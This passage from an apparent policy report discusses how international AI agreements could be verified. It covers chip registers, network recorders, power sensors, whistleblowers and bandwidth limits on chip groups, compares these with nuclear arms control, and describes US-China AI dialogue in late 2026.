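China responded to the findings by inspecting factories across the country, closing illegal production sites and promising better monitoring, although officials said the violations they had found were too small to explain the measured rise. The same stations then recorded a rapid fall. Sunyoung Park and colleagues (2021) estimated emissions from eastern China at 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below the pre-rise average of 7,200 tonnes a year. Global emissions also returned to about their earlier level.

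The timing suggests that enforcement worked, though atmospheric data cannot show which measures mattered. The case was easier than a disputed nuclear test. The emissions continued for years, so researchers could collect more data while governments argued, and China could correct the problem by acting against private firms without admitting that the state had cheated.

### Designs for verifying AI agreements

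An AI agreement might limit the size of training runs or require safety tests before a model's release. Baker and colleagues split the checking of such rules into two tasks. Inspectors would verify that declared computing matched the operator's description and followed the rules, and they would look for undeclared computing in known and hidden data centres. Nuclear inspectors similarly check a state's declared material and search for undeclared activity.

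The proposal covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. For that scale it describes six layers of evidence.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Logs of what the chip did | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network recorders | Copies of data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
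| Power and other physical sensors | A check that declared work adds up | Needs trusted computers to repeat some of the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources | Hard for other countries to check |

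The six layers are meant to be largely independent, each able to verify compliance by itself. If each missed a given violation half the time, six independent layers would all miss it once in 64 cases. But the register matters as much as the sensors, because chips that never entered it would have no recorder or sensor attached, and their owner could disable the features inside them. The three technical layers would then fail together, and the other three would all miss the violation one time in eight.

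*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes ways to locate AI chips, show that known chips are not doing a large training run, and check that test results belong to the model a company uses. It stresses that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. For example, inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

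One of its proposals limits what chips can do instead of recording what they did. Inspectors would allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips, but only a slow connection to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space, but groups could not easily train a model together.

Suppose a group has an outside link of 100 megabits a second. Producing 10,000 words or parts of words a second, at 4 bytes each, would use only about 0.3 megabits a second. But to train a model with 100 billion parameters, groups might have to exchange 200 gigabytes after every step. Each exchange would take 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours, and 10,000 steps would take five years. If a new training method needed exchanges only once every 100 steps, the total would drop to about 18 days. The paper names progress in this kind of distributed training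 as one of the main difficulties for verification.

For the third goal, the chip would run the test in a sealed area of its memory that neither side could read. Inspectors would check that the model in that area was the one the company had trained or was offering to users. The sealed area would protect the company's secrets, but current chips may not be secure against a well-funded government. Researchers also cannot yet test reliably for many of the properties an agreement might cover.

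Both proposals depend on devices that nobody has finished. The mechanisms paper says most of its approaches need years of research first. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress. They consider the three layers that rely on people the closest to ready. They also warn that monitoring could leak secrets or concentrate power, and they would require several parties to approve the use of any device that could switch chips off as well as monitor them.

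### What carries over from arms control

The proposals take practices directly from arms control, such as declarations, seals, cameras and equipment that both sides have examined. They also offer an answer to the problem at Nyonoksa. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and note that nuclear safeguards already treat a state's refusal as grounds to presume the worst. If an AI agreement required continuous sensor data, an operator could not withhold the data by calling the transfer voluntary.

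The comparison with explosion monitoring is weaker. A nuclear test sends waves through the whole planet, and stations in other countries can record them without the tester's consent. A training run sends out no such signal, so outsiders need the operator's cooperation to get access or place sensors on the site.

The test ban also forbids every nuclear explosion, while AI agreements would allow most computing. Finding fission products from a recent test would therefore establish a violation, but an inspector who found 10,000 chips running would still have to work out what they were doing, using models and data that their owner has good reasons to keep secret.

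Unlike a ban on explosions, a fixed limit on computing may also become outdated. As training methods improve, a model of the same ability takes less computing, so developers could stay below the limit and still build what it was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from verification, because even perfect verification of a technical rule cannot show that the rule makes anyone safer.

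AI verification can copy arms control more closely in its choice of what to track. Nuclear safeguards concentrate on uranium and plutonium because they are hard to make and every weapon needs one of them. Advanced AI chips also come from a narrow supply chain, so inspectors could track them from the factory. But the mechanisms paper warns that many moderately sized sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, could work together on a large training run. Inspectors might then have to monitor far more sites than the few largest data centres.

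### What exists in late 2026

Researchers have tested some tools that could help verify AI development, including power probes on single chips, and Nvidia is developing location checks. No international agreement uses these tools for that purpose. Companies have made voluntary safety commitments, but Baker and colleagues cite cases in which leading developers fell short of theirs or published safety frameworks that contained no commitments.

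In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes his speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), and Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue* gives a similar account.

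The warning channel resembles the consultation stage of the test ban, since it lets one government ask or tell another about an event. But as Bessent described it, the channel would carry only what each government chose to say. He mentioned no sensors, inspections or shared records that could be used to check those statements.

Bessent also told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a text, nobody can say which decisions the understanding covers or what "taking part" requires, so an inspector would not know what to look for. Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, which makes an international inspectorate unlikely while he is in office.
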